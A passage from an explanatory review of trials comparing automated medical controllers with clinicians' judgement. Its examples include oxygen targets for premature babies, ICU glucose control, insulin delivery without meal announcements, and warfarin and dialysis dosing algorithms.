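The result eases the worry that a controller could hide a baby's deterioration by raising the oxygen. If this happened often, more babies in the automatic group should have died or had serious complications, and Franz and colleagues saw no sign of that. They also report four serious software incidents, none of which appeared to cause harm, and recommend testing the algorithms before routine use.

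### Anaesthetists with and without a depth monitor

The bispectral index, which many anaesthesia controllers use to measure depth of anaesthesia, may add little to an anaesthetist's own judgement. *Bispectral Index-guided Anesthesia for Older Patients Having Noncardiac Surgery* (2025) reports a trial of 6,982 patients aged 65 or older who had planned surgery at 21 Chinese hospitals. For half of them, anaesthetists could see the index and adjusted the drugs to keep it between 40 and 60. For the other half, the monitor recorded the index but hid it, and anaesthetists relied on clinical judgement. The index averaged 47 in the first group and 46 in the second. A year later, 10.2% of the first group and 10.0% of the second had died, and complications within 30 days were equally common in both.

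This trial tested a monitor rather than a controller, because anaesthetists adjusted the drugs in both groups. It is good evidence that they can judge the average depth of anaesthesia without seeing the index, presumably from the patient's age, blood pressure and response to surgery. But a patient who stays at 46 and one who swings between 30 and 62 can have the same average, so the trial does not show that a person could hold the depth as steadily as a controller can. It also does not show that 40 to 60 is the best range, because testing that would have required different depths in the two groups.

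A much smaller trial, *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, 2020), found a possible benefit from automation in 90 patients aged 60 or older in Brussels. One controller adjusted the anaesthetic and the painkiller using the bispectral index. A second gave fluid to improve the amount of blood the heart pumped with each beat, and a third adjusted the ventilator to keep exhaled carbon dioxide in range. Anaesthetists in the control group could see the same index and had the same target of 40 to 60.

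A week after surgery, the median score on a 30-point test of memory, attention and other mental abilities had fallen by 1 point in the control group and not at all in the automated group. The difference remained at three months, but a more detailed set of cognitive tests showed no difference between the groups. When Joosten and colleagues adjusted the later scores for each patient's score before surgery, the gap at one week shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant.

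Even if the benefit is real, automation may not have caused it, because the groups also differed in their doctors, monitoring and fluids. Three of the investigators treated everyone in the automated group, while colleagues outside the study treated the controls. Every patient in the automated group had continuous monitoring of the heart's output, and the fluid controller followed a set strategy, whereas the control group's anaesthetists chose their own monitoring and fluids. Doctors in the automated group also overrode the controllers' upper limits on propofol in 9 patients and on remifentanil in 13, because the limits were keeping the index from reaching its target.

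### Tight glucose control in intensive care

Staff and controller had much the same target in all these comparisons, but the target itself can be wrong. Glucose often rises in severe illness, even in people without diabetes. In 2001 a team in Leuven, Belgium, reported that keeping glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL reduced deaths in a mainly surgical intensive care unit from 8.0% to 4.6%, and many hospitals adopted the lower target. Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR* notes that in 2006 a second trial at the same centre, in medical patients, did not find the same reduction in deaths.

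The largest trial, NICE-SUGAR, came three years later. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reported on 6,104 patients randomized to a glucose target of either 81 to 108 mg/dL or 180 mg/dL or less. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the first group and 24.9% of the second had died, or one extra death for every 38 patients treated to the tight target. A hospital that had installed an excellent controller in 2002 and set it to 80 to 110 mg/dL might therefore have had more deaths than with a looser target, even though the controller kept patients in range most of the time.

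The tight target alone may not have caused the harm, though. Severe low glucose (40 mg/dL or less) occurred in 6.8% of the tight group and 0.5% of the other. If readings vary around the target with a standard deviation of 25 mg/dL, about one in 70 falls below 40 at a target of 95, and almost none do at 145. If a better controller halved that standard deviation, almost none would fall below 40 at a target of 95 either. A tight target may therefore be dangerous only because staff can't hold glucose close enough to it, and the lowest safe target may depend on who or what is controlling the glucose.

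*Hypoglycemia and risk of death in critically ill patients* examined the low glucose readings in the NICE-SUGAR trial. Patients who had them were more likely to die, and the risk was even higher for those with moderately low glucose on more than one day. But the association was also strong in patients whose glucose fell very low without insulin treatment. The treatment could not have caused those lows, so some of them were probably signs of severe illness rather than causes of death.

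A later trial comes closer to separating the effect of the target from the effect of how well glucose is held to it. Gunst and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*, randomized 9,230 patients in Belgium to a target of 80 to 110 mg/dL or to insulin only when glucose exceeded 215 mg/dL. In the tight group, a computer program calculated the insulin doses and nurses gave them. Severe low glucose occurred in 1.0% of that group and 0.7% of the other, and 90-day deaths were similar at 10.5% and 10.1%. Good control seems to have removed most of the danger of the tight target without making it beneficial. The comparison with NICE-SUGAR isn't exact, because Gunst and colleagues' patients were much less likely to die and did not receive early feeding through a vein.

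### Oxygen targets in premature babies

For extremely premature babies, too much oxygen can damage the retina and too little can be fatal. Doctors long disagreed about where to keep oxygen saturation within the range of 85 to 95%. Five research groups planned similar trials and agreed in advance to combine their results as the NeOProM collaboration. Askie and colleagues published the combined results in 2018. The trials randomized 4,965 babies born before 28 weeks to a target saturation of 85 to 89% or 91 to 95%.

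The researchers altered the oximeters to hide each baby's assigned range from staff. The screen showed about 90% when a baby in either group was in the middle of its range. Nurses aimed for the same displayed numbers in both groups, usually 88 to 92%, with the same training and effort, so only the hidden target differed. By the age of about two, 19.9% of the babies assigned to the lower range had died, compared with 17.1% in the higher range. Severe bowel disease was also more common in the lower range (9.2% against 6.9%), but fewer babies in that group needed treatment for damage to the retina (10.9% against 14.9%).

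Partway through the British and Australian trials, a software correction fixed a calibration fault that had distorted some oximeter readings, and brought babies closer to their assigned ranges. Among the 1,187 babies treated with the corrected oximeters, 23.1% of those assigned to the lower range died, compared with 15.9% of those assigned to the higher range. With the original oximeters, there was no clear difference in deaths. The researchers did not randomize the timing of the correction, so other changes may have contributed. Still, a controller set to the lower range, 85 to 89%, could well have had the same effect as the corrected oximeters by holding babies closer to the worse target.

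### Why accuracy can't replace the right target

A simple calculation separates the harm of a wrong target from the harm of inaccurate control. Let $b$ be the best level for the patient, and suppose that harm grows with the square of the distance from it. If the actual level averages $m$ and varies around that average with standard deviation $s$, the expected harm is

$$(m-b)^2 + s^2$$

A good controller reduces $s$ and brings $m$ close to the target. If the target is wrong, the first term remains. In the invented example below, the best saturation is 93%.

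| Who adjusts the oxygen | Target | Average saturation | Standard deviation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 93% | 93% | 2 | 4 |
| Staff | 93% | 93% | 4 | 16 |
| Staff | 87% | 90% | 4 | 25 |
| Controller | 87% | 87% | 2 | 40 |

The controller does better than the staff with the right target but worse with the wrong one, because the staff let the saturation drift upwards and happen to come closer to the best level. If they had kept the average at exactly 87%, their expected harm would have been 52, and the controller would again have done better. When the target is poor, staff therefore do better than the controller only if they deviate from it in the right direction. Staff often allow slightly too much oxygen because they fear giving too little, which would have helped babies in the lower NeOProM range but would hurt a patient whose target was already too high.

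Sometimes the target hardly matters within a wide range. ATS Conference News reports that in UK-ROX, a very large trial in ventilated adults, 90-day deaths did not differ between a lower oxygen target and standard treatment. If survival is about the same at either level, a controller that prevents small deviations around one of them is unlikely to change it much. This may partly explain why steadier oxygen did not improve survival in ACTiVE.

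### Whether a controller could learn the target

A supporter of automation could reply that the controller should learn the best target as well as how to reach it. It already learns how a patient responds to insulin, from hundreds of glucose readings a day. But survival gives it only one result per patient, and the differences between good and bad targets are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between death rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a trial needs about

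$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients in each group. For the NeOProM death rates of 19.9% and 17.1%, that is about 3,000 babies per group. A hospital that treats 100 such babies a year would need 60 years. NICE-SUGAR needed thousands of patients for the same reason. The Bottom Line's *NICE-SUGAR* gives its planned size as 6,100, for a 90% chance of detecting a 3.8-point difference.

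With fewer patients, a learning program could easily settle on the wrong target. After 200 babies in each range, there is nearly a one in four chance that the worse range will have had fewer deaths. After 1,000 in each, the chance is still about one in 20. Experienced doctors can be misled in the same way, because they see far fewer patients than that. So neither a bedside device nor a doctor's own experience is a good guide to which oxygen range saves more lives.

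A program that collected results from hundreds of hospitals could gather enough patients. It would still need to assign targets at random, because doctors may choose different targets for sicker patients, and differences in survival would then partly reflect how ill the patients were. This would in effect be a randomized trial, and it would likewise need consent and someone to stop it if one target proved harmful. The program could assign more patients to the target that seemed better as results came in, but early results are often misleading.

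A program that learned from a surrogate outcome, such as blood glucose or ventilation quality, would avoid the long wait for data on deaths, but the surrogate could be misleading. In NICE-SUGAR, the group with lower glucose had more deaths, and in ACTiVE, ventilation quality improved but survival did not. A program that learned from either measurement alone would have rated its treatment as successful.

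The best target may also differ between types of patient, which makes it even harder to learn because each type needs enough cases of its own. The LIVE study matched ventilator settings to the pattern of damage in each patient's lungs, but this did not reduce deaths overall, as ICCN and Nieman point out in *The Right Idea With the Wrong Tools*. Doctors had misclassified the lungs of about a fifth of the patients, who then received settings meant for a different pattern of damage. A controller with a separate target for each type of patient would depend on the same classification.

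No amount of data can determine how a program should weigh one kind of harm against another. In NeOProM, fewer babies died in the higher oxygen range, but more were treated for damage to the retina, so the better range for a program to target would have depended on which harm it was meant to prevent. The researchers' agreed main outcome, death or major disability, occurred in 53.5% of babies in the lower range and 51.6% in the higher, a difference that could be due to chance. That outcome alone would have been little basis for choosing either range.

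## Experiments that add or remove the person's input to an insulin controller

Insulin delivery allows the cleanest test of how much a person's input helps a controller, because researchers can remove the meal announcements and keep the patient, sensor and algorithm the same. Ventilator trials such as ACTiVE could not do this because they automated many staff decisions at once. The effect of a meal on glucose also wears off within hours, so the same person can try both methods within a few weeks. Any difference in results is then roughly what the announcements add to the information from the sensor.

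The test has several weaknesses. Participants know whether they are announcing their meals, and those who stop may start eating smaller ones. An adaptive controller may carry over adjustments from the previous phase. People also vary greatly in how carefully they announce meals, so the same experiment can show a large effect in one group and almost none in another.

### One meal without a dose

In *Fully closed-loop control with ultra-rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, Thabit, Lim and colleagues (2025) imitated a forgotten mealtime dose. On two separate days, 18 adults with type 1 diabetes ate a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrate at 11 a.m. and let the CamAPS FX controller adjust their insulin without their input. Their glucose was in range for only 19% of the next four hours with a standard fast-acting insulin and 23% with a newer, faster one. Over the whole eight-hour session,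 it was in range 40% of the time with the standard insulin and 49% with the faster one, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. Glucose hardly ever fell too low with either insulin.

If someone ate three such meals a day and stayed in range the rest of the time, their time in range with the standard insulin would be about 60%. A controller that detects meals can probably do better. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, summarizes a 2020 crossover trial by Palisaitis and colleagues in which participants ate lunch without announcing it. Over the next four hours, glucose was too high 74% of the time with an ordinary controller and 58% of the time with one that also detected meals. Even with meal detection, glucose was in range only 41% of the time.

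The systematic review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* found 44 studies that combined meal detection with automatic dosing. Of these, 30 used only simulations, with no patients.

### Nine weeks with and without announcements

MiniMed, which makes the 780G pump, has developed an algorithm called Vivera that works with or without meal announcements. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026), a report from a diabetes technology conference, describes how it handles an unannounced meal. The algorithm estimates how much carbohydrate the insulin has not yet covered and predicts glucose over the next four hours. It then gives the largest dose that keeps the prediction above the target.

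Tirosh and colleagues published the first trial in October 2026. Isaacs reports that 24 adults with type 1 diabetes used the algorithm for three consecutive three-week periods. Time in range was 82.3% in the first period, when they announced every meal; 73.8% in the second, when they announced none; and 76.7% in the third, when they announced as many as they liked. The 8.5-point drop from the first period to the second is about two hours a day. Glucose was below 54 mg/dL for only 0.2 to 0.3% of the time in every period, so it was probably too high for most of the lost time.

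Everyone went through the three periods in the same order, which makes the figures harder to interpret. Close Concerns describes interim results for 14 of the adults, in which time in range rose during the three weeks without announcements as the algorithm adapted, so the average for that period probably understates how well the algorithm would eventually do alone. Some of the improvement in the third period may also have come from further adaptation by the algorithm, or from a different pump that participants used for part of that period, rather than from the meals they chose to announce.

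The participants already had very good glucose control. On the 780G, their glucose had been in range about 83% of the time, and their average HbA1c was 6.9%. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects glucose over the past two or three months. People who announce their meals this well can lose the most glucose control if they stop announcing them.

A parallel study of 13 children and teenagers, with an average HbA1c of 7.6%, found a similar loss. According to Close Concerns, their time in range was 74% when they announced all meals, 65% when they announced none and 68% when they could choose. But before the study they had reached only 68% on the 780G, while announcing nearly five meals a day. A family deciding whether to change systems might care more about the 3-point drop from the 780G to the study period without announcements than about the 9-point gap between announcing all meals and none. The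 780G may work fairly well when users occasionally miss a dose, since MiniMed (2026) reports 76.3% in range on days with missed doses among users with the recommended settings.

### Why the open-source trials found less

*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss in CLOSE IT, a randomized trial of an open-source system. All 73 adults announced their meals for 12 weeks. For the next 12 weeks, 36 stopped and 37 continued. In the last two weeks, time in range was 66% in the group that stopped and 69% in the group that continued. After adjustment for earlier results, time in range was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements, with a plausible range from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher. This met the trial's standard for being no worse, as Lal and colleagues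 note, but the data are still compatible with losing an hour and a half of time in range a day.

One reason for the smaller loss may be the algorithm. Lal and colleagues explain that OpenAPS, which the trial used, responds to an unexpected rise in glucose with a series of small extra doses and cuts background insulin to compensate, so more of the insulin starts working early. Another possible reason is that the group that stopped announcing had more than two months to adjust before the researchers measured the result, whereas the Vivera figure is an average that includes the first days.

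I would be wrong, however, to credit the algorithm with the whole difference.

 

The announcements in CLOSE IT may have been less useful. Participants who kept announcing their meals spent 69% of the time in range, less than the Vivera participants did without announcing any. A small gap between announcing and not announcing can mean that a controller works well without announcements, or that the announcements were late, inaccurate or often missing. CLOSE IT can't distinguish between these explanations. Small meals are an unlikely explanation because the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

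In Pancreas4ALL, which Lal and colleagues also describe, 16 adolescents at a residential camp used a version of the same open-source system for three periods of three days in random order. They entered exact amounts of carbohydrate in one period, roughly described each meal in another and announced nothing in the third. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three, but the study was too small to establish whether announcing meals makes a difference.

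A rough calculation shows what such a trial could have missed. Suppose that the change in a person's time in range from one period to another has a standard deviation of 10 points. With 16 people, the smallest average difference that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

$$\frac{2.8 \times 10}{\sqrt{16}} = 7 \text{ points}$$

A loss as large as Vivera's would probably have shown up, but a loss of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The only hint of a difference was in low glucose. The adolescents spent 1.05% of the time below 54 mg/dL when they entered exact amounts and none when they did not, perhaps because a large early dose is hard to correct.

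A third kind of trial changes the controller and the announcements together. In the multicentre trial *FCL@Home* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues, 2026), 34 people spent one week on a fully closed loop from the University of Virginia and one week on their usual hybrid system. Close Concerns reports that average glucose with the new system was no worse, within a margin of 10 mg/dL, and that control was better overnight. Few people eat at night, so the overnight gain presumably came from a better algorithm, and it may have partly offset worse daytime control without announcements. The same university is now testing one algorithm in 22 people with announcements, without them and with a mixture, which should show the effect of announcements more clearly.

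### How exact an announcement has to be

People often miscount carbohydrates. *Simple Meal Bolusing on Automated Insulin Delivery* (Sawyer, 2026) cites a study in which only 34 of 101 adolescents could estimate the carbohydrates to within 10 grams in at least four of six meals. Several trials have therefore tested whether a rough meal size is enough.

Simple arithmetic suggests that a rough estimate of meal size should often be enough. Suppose that a person needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and can announce only a small meal (30 grams), a medium one (60) or a large one (90). Within that range, the largest error comes from a meal halfway between two sizes, such as 75 grams. If the person enters it as 60 grams, the pump gives 6 of the 7.5 units straight away, and feedback can add the rest. If the person enters 90 grams, the pump gives 1.5 units too many, which it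 can offset by stopping a background rate of 1 unit an hour for an hour and a half. Without any announcement, the pump gives none of the 7.5 units until glucose rises.

Sawyer tested these three sizes in a crossover trial with 31 people aged 14 to 26, who used several different hybrid closed loops. For four weeks they chose a size, and for another four they counted carbohydrates exactly. Time in range was 64.2% with the sizes and 66.0% with exact counting, and the trial ruled out a loss of more than about 4 percentage points from using the sizes.

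Exact carbohydrate counting had a clearer advantage in a trial by Petrovski and colleagues, which Sawyer summarizes. They randomly assigned 34 adolescents on the 780G either to count carbohydrate or to choose among three amounts that a dietitian had set for them. In a smaller study by Minsky and colleagues, 14 adults on the same pump first counted carbohydrate, then entered one fixed amount for every meal, and finally entered one, two or three times that amount.

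| Study | Exact counting | Simple announcement | Type of simple announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrovski and colleagues | 80.3% | 73.5% | Three personal meal sizes |
| Sawyer | 66.0% | 64.2% | 30, 60 or 90 grams |
| Minsky and colleagues | 77.7% | 75.4% | One fixed amount |
| Minsky and colleagues | 77.7% | 80.5% | One, two or three times a fixed amount |

The difference between the first two trials probably reflects how well people counted. Petrovski's counting group reached 80% time in range and was still about 7 points ahead after a year. In Sawyer's trial, 90% of participants had been making educated guesses beforehand, and four weeks of counting after a short refresher raised time in range by only about 2 points. Exact counting has some benefit for people who can do it accurately and keep doing it.

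An announcement with one fixed amount conveys only that a meal is starting, yet Minsky's participants lost just 2.3 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the engineering argument that much of an announcement's value comes from its timing. But the adults tried the methods in a fixed order, so practice may have improved results with the later methods, and 14 people are too few for much confidence.

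If the controller mainly needs the timing of meals, another sensor might supply it. BioSpace's *MiniMed 780G System Demonstrates Superiority Over Multiple Daily Injections with CGM* describes a small study in which 17 people wore a smartwatch that recognized the hand movements of eating and signaled the meal to the pump. Over five days, their glucose was in range 80.6% of the time without their entering any carbohydrates. Such a watch would supply some of the information that otherwise only the person has, but it could not report a meal before the first bite.

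### Changing the settings

Clinicians also spend a good deal of time on the pump's settings, but with a closed loop the average benefit seems to be small.

*Clinical Management and Pump Parameter Adjustment of the Control-IQ Closed-Loop Control System* (O'Malley, Messer and colleagues, 2021) examined 607 occasions when someone changed a participant's settings during a six-month trial. Some of the 168 participants used Control-IQ, and the others had a pump and a glucose sensor without closed-loop control. With Control-IQ, time in range was 71.2% in the week before a change and 71.3% in the week after. Without closed-loop control, it rose from 61.0% to 62.9%.

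The settings may matter so little on average because feedback makes up for a background insulin rate that is too low. A mealtime dose is different because the pump calculates it directly from the announced carbohydrate and the carbohydrate ratio (how many grams one unit of insulin covers). When clinicians strengthened this ratio for Control-IQ users, the share of time after meals with glucose above 180 mg/dL fell from 43.1% to 36.0%. When they weakened it, the median share of time after meals below 70 mg/dL fell from 1.8% to 0.7%. Weakening the ratio can be worthwhile even if total time in range does not rise.

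Time in range rose most, from 51.2% to 57.7%, in the Control-IQ users who had started with the highest HbA1c. Better settings may have helped them, but clinicians often change settings after a bad week, and glucose control tends to improve after a bad week even without a change. The same bias should have made changing settings look useful in the whole group, so the lack of any overall gain is more convincing than the gain in this subgroup.

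Letting patients explore the settings themselves may work better. Kovatchev, Colmegna and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery*, tested "digital twins", computer models that simulate how a particular person's glucose responds to insulin. UVA School of Medicine (2025) gives the example of a user who tries a different overnight insulin rate on the model before programming it into the pump. Over six months, time in range rose from 72% to 77%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the increase may come from participants' extra attention to their diabetes.

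A controller can also find an insulin dose that a person then uses without it. Close Concerns describes a trial in adults with type 2 diabetes who injected a daily background dose of insulin. Doctors usually raise this dose in small steps, and reaching an effective one can take about 16 weeks. While an automated system adjusted the participants' background insulin for a short time, their time in range rose by about 20 percentage points to 67%. Their glucose then stayed stable when they went back to injections at the dose the system had found. The trial had only 16 participants, though, and a comparison group whose dose was adjusted from continuous sensor readings did about as well, so the speed may be due more to frequent data than to the controller.

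### Controllers and software in place of the clinician's settings

With the iLet, which its developers call a bionic pancreas, clinicians no longer choose most of these settings. The device needs only the user's body weight to start and then calculates doses itself, though users still announce meals. HCPLive's *iLet Bionic Pancreas Improves Glycemic Control, Time in Target Range* describes a 13-week trial that randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79, 219 to the device and 107 to their usual insulin treatment plus a glucose sensor they could read.

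Children's National Hospital's *Multicenter trial finds bionic pancreas improves Type 1 diabetes management* reports that the iLet bionic pancreas kept glucose in the normal range more effectively than usual care. Good results clearly don't require a clinician's settings, at least over three months. But the trial changed much more than the settings. It also did not compare the iLet with the same device under a skilled clinician's control, so it can't show whether the clinician would have improved the doses further.

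The device's safety is also less certain than its effect on glucose control. According to Drug Topics' *Improved Glycemic Control, Time in Target Range Found with iLet Bionic Pancreas*, there were 17.7 severe low-glucose events per 100 participant-years with the device and 10.8 with usual care. Over 13 weeks, that is about ten events against three, too few to tell whether the device raised the risk. Time below 54 mg/dL was the same in both groups.

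*Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (2020) reports ADVICE4U, a trial that compared software with experts more directly. The trial randomly assigned 108 pump users aged 10 to 21 to have their settings adjusted every three weeks by either software or physicians at specialized academic centres. After six months, time in range was 50.2% with the software and 51.6% with the physicians. The physicians' group had three severe events (two of low glucose and one of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid when insulin runs short), and the software group had none.

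The software was as good as the experts, but neither achieved good control. Glucose was still out of range for half of each day, and the main problem was probably something other than the settings, such as missed mealtime doses or the lack of a controller to correct errors between reviews. The trial also tested only the choice of settings from pump and sensor data. A physician who talks to a patient may learn about exam stress or a new sport, and the trial provides little evidence of what that knowledge adds.

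Experts also disagree about the right settings. In *Adjustment of Insulin Pump Settings in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Nimri, Oron and Muller found that physicians differed considerably in the changes they recommended, and that the software's recommendations were similar to the physicians'. Agreement with physicians is therefore a rather loose standard. If physicians and software use the same pump data, they may also make similar errors, in which case a physician's review of the software's advice would add little.

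In a later study, people had more opportunity to override an app from the same software family. Close Concerns reports that 45 people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes who injected insulin received weekly dose recommendations for ten weeks. Fewer than a fifth of those who took only background insulin overrode more than 20% of the recommendations. Among those who also injected at meals, about two-thirds overrode at least 20%. Time with low glucose fell from 3.7% to 2.7% overall, and the background-only group benefited most. The study had no control group and did not test whether the overrides were right, so it does not show whether people with more complicated treatment improved on the app's recommendations or chose worse doses.

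### What the effort is worth

Even when an announcement improves glucose, making it may take more effort than the benefit is worth to the person. Sawyer cites an international survey in which 82% of adults with type 1 diabetes and 93% of parents said that dosing 15 to 20 minutes before meals had a negative effect on their lifestyle. In the same survey, doubt about the right insulin dose led 19% of the adults and 44% of the parents to pass up a meal out at least weekly.

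In the Vivera interim analysis, adults announced about four meals a day when they had to. If those announcements account for the full 8.5 points, each one added roughly half an hour in range. When participants could choose, the adults gave themselves only about two mealtime doses a day, and the younger group went from nearly five announcements to about one dose. Most participants apparently preferred to give up some time in range to avoid the effort, but Isaacs notes that the researchers have not yet measured how burdensome each method felt.

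Sawyer measured the burden of mealtime dosing on a scale where higher scores are worse. Participants rated it 2.43 when they counted carbohydrates exactly and 1.60 when they chose a meal size. Choosing a meal size reduced their time in range by 1.7 percentage points, or about 25 minutes a day. Thabit and colleagues cite an international consensus that links each 5-point increase in time in range to a meaningful reduction in the risk of complications. By that standard, these participants lost little by using simple meal sizes, whereas the Vivera adults would have lost a meaningful amount of time in range by giving up all announcements.

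Average results don't show who would find this trade easiest. Someone who forgets half their mealtime doses may lose nothing by switching to a system that doesn't need them, and not having to remember doses may help them keep using it.

Clinicians can make this effort a condition of treatment. Sawyer cites a survey of 192 clinicians who prescribe pumps for children, in which 80% considered it important that patients could demonstrate carbohydrate counting and 25% required patients to meet an HbA1c goal. Such rules may keep pumps from the people who would benefit most from automation.

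### The 2026 requirements for a fully closed loop

The Breakthrough T1D roadmap of October 2026 includes relief from this work in its definition of success. Isaacs reports that a fully closed loop must perform without requiring users to announce meals or activity. The roadmap does not prescribe a technology, so a system could use a second hormone, an extra sensor or an additional drug if it meets the same standards.

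The grades depend on time in the tighter range (70 to 140 mg/dL). Class 3 requires more than 50%, Class 2 more than 70%, and Class 1 more than 90%. Vivera's adult users spent 73.8% of the time in the wider range without announcements, which suggests that they would just reach Class 3. The younger users, at 65% in the wider range, and those in CLOSE IT, at 66%, would probably fall short.

The higher classes require much better glucose control than most people achieve, even with announcements. Close Concerns reports that 780G users with the recommended settings and a new sensor averaged 80% of the time in the usual range but only 57% in the tighter one. People without diabetes average 93% in the tighter range, so a Class 1 system would have to control glucose almost as well as a healthy pancreas does.

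The roadmap also requires trials to enrol representative participants, a sensible guard against testing a system only on highly engaged people who eat little carbohydrate. People who start with high distress or poor quality of life must improve meaningfully, and those already doing well must not get worse. The first Vivera trial would not have met these requirements, because it enrolled well-controlled adults and did not measure burden.

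Exercise is tested separately. For the top grade, Class 1a, users must complete 30 minutes of standardized moderate exercise without their glucose falling below 54 mg/dL. They start with glucose in the tighter range and must not have eaten carbohydrate in the previous two hours, which limits the insulin still acting in the body. The test is therefore easier than an unplanned bicycle ride after lunch, when a large dose may still be working. Rayhan Lal, a Stanford physician who has type 1 diabetes and has gone without mealtime doses for years, told the conference that exercise remains the greatest challenge for full automation. Movement sensors detect exercise imperfectly and may not measure its intensity, but the person usually knows about it in advance.

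## Treatment records in which the person and the algorithm disagreed

Most trials of meal announcements have involved only a few dozen people. Ordinary care produces much larger records, some with thousands of cases in which a person gave a different dose from the one an algorithm recommended. Researchers can compare the outcomes in those cases with the outcomes when the person accepted the recommendation.

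The main weakness of this method is that people override more often in difficult cases. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 dosing decisions are easy and 100 are hard. Overriding has no effect on the results of easy decisions, but it raises the chance of a good result in hard ones from 40% to 60%. The operator overrides 40 easy decisions and 60 hard ones.

| | Good results when the operator accepted the dose | Good results when the operator overrode it |
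|---|---|---|
| Easy decisions | 774 of 860 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Hard decisions | 16 of 40 (40%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| All decisions | 790 of 900 (88%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

These overrides did no harm and produced 12 good results that the algorithm's doses would not have, yet in the bottom row they look 16 points worse than accepting the dose. Statisticians call this confounding. Comparing hard cases with other hard cases removes it, but only if the record shows which cases were hard. Often nobody wrote down the reason for the override, such as a patient's grey face or an uncounted slice of cake. Confounding can also make overrides look better than they are. If only the most attentive pump wearers override, their good results may come from their attention rather than from the overrides.

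### Warfarin clinics that did and did not follow the rule

Warfarin slows blood clotting and prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors adjust the dose based on a blood test, the international normalized ratio (INR), which should be between 2 and 3. The patient risks a stroke if the INR is too low and a serious bleed if it is too high. No machine delivers the drug, but the doctor acts as the controller, adjusting the dose from measurements taken days or weeks apart.

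The RE-LY trial, which compared warfarin with a newer drug, dabigatran, gave doctors a simple algorithm for dosing warfarin. They were to leave the dose alone if the INR was in range and otherwise change the weekly dose by 10 to 15%. *Variation in warfarin dose adjustment practice* (2012) examined the trial's 6,022 warfarin patients at 912 centres in 44 countries. For each additional 10 percentage points of agreement between a centre's doses and the algorithm, its patients spent about 6 percentage points more of their time in range and had an 8% lower rate of strokes, other clots and major bleeds.

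Comparing whole centres avoids the worst confounding, because every centre has some difficult patients. But the researchers could not tell whether doctors had used the algorithm, so doctors who had never read it counted as following it if their doses matched its recommendations.

A bigger worry is that good control may produce agreement with the algorithm. When the INR is in range, the algorithm recommends no change, which most doctors would choose anyway. Suppose doctors everywhere follow the algorithm in 90% of in-range decisions and 50% of other decisions. Agreement would then be 72% at a centre whose patients are in range 55% of the time and 76% at one whose patients are in range 65% of the time, though the doctors behave identically. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, centres and countries, which probably removes only part of this effect.

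Doctors seem to depart from the rule often when the INR is out of range. *The Quality of Anticoagulation Therapy among Warfarin-Treated Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, a primary care study, found that they left the dose unchanged after about 40% of out-of-range results. The study had no information on other illnesses that might have influenced the doctors. Some of these decisions were presumably right, since a single stray reading does not always justify changing the dose.

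Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, tested whether a program could learn a better dosing rule from treatment records. They trained it on 22,502 warfarin patients from three other trials, rewarding it for each day that the INR was in range, and then compared its recommendations with the doses that 5,730 RE-LY patients had received. Agreement with the program that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 6.8 percentage points more time in range and an 11% lower rate of strokes, clots and bleeds. The same difference in agreement with a simple rule like the one in RE-LY was associated with 6.1 percentage points more time in range and a 10% lower rate of these events, so the program was hardly better. A second version that also used age, ethnicity, other drugs and similar details did no better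 than the first, which used only INR readings and doses.

Centres that followed the warfarin algorithm may have given better care in general. To check this, Petch and colleagues looked at RE-LY's dabigatran patients, who took a fixed dose but should also have done better if general care was better. Their event rate fell by 4% for each 10 points of agreement, with a plausible range from a 10% fall to a 2% rise. Petch and colleagues conclude that general quality of care is not the explanation. However, chance could explain the difference between this 4% and the 11% for warfarin patients, so better general care could still account for part of the result.

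Some overrides in the same records looked absurd. Doctors had sharply cut the dose when the INR was already below 1.5, which raises the risk of stroke. Petch and colleagues reviewed these cases and found that the doctors had temporarily stopped warfarin because of an extreme reading or an event such as emergency surgery. A doctor who stops a blood thinner before an operation is acting on information about the patient's current situation that an algorithm limited to INR readings and past doses lacks.

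### Anaemia drugs in dialysis

People on dialysis often have anaemia because their failing kidneys make too little of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Drugs such as darbepoetin act like this hormone. Too low a dose leaves the patient anaemic, and high doses are associated with more strokes and clots. The right dose is hard to judge, partly because red cells live for months and the blood count responds slowly.

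The dialysis company Fresenius Medical Care makes software called the Anemia Control Model. Every month it predicts how a patient's haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red cells, would respond to various doses and suggests the dose with the best expected result. The kidney specialist accepts or rejects the suggestion.

*An international observational study suggests that artificial intelligence for clinical decision support* (2016) followed 752 patients in three clinics for a year before the software arrived and a year after. The share of haemoglobin values on target rose from 70.6% to 76.6%, and reached 83.2% when doctors carried out the suggestions. If doctors accepted two-thirds of the suggestions, for instance, only about 63% of values would have been on target after a rejection, which is lower than before the software arrived. The rejections may not have caused this, because doctors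 may well have rejected suggestions mainly for patients with an infection or a recent bleed, whose haemoglobin would have missed the target on any dose. The 6-point overall rise is a better guide to the software's effect because it includes every patient, though other things may have changed between the two years.

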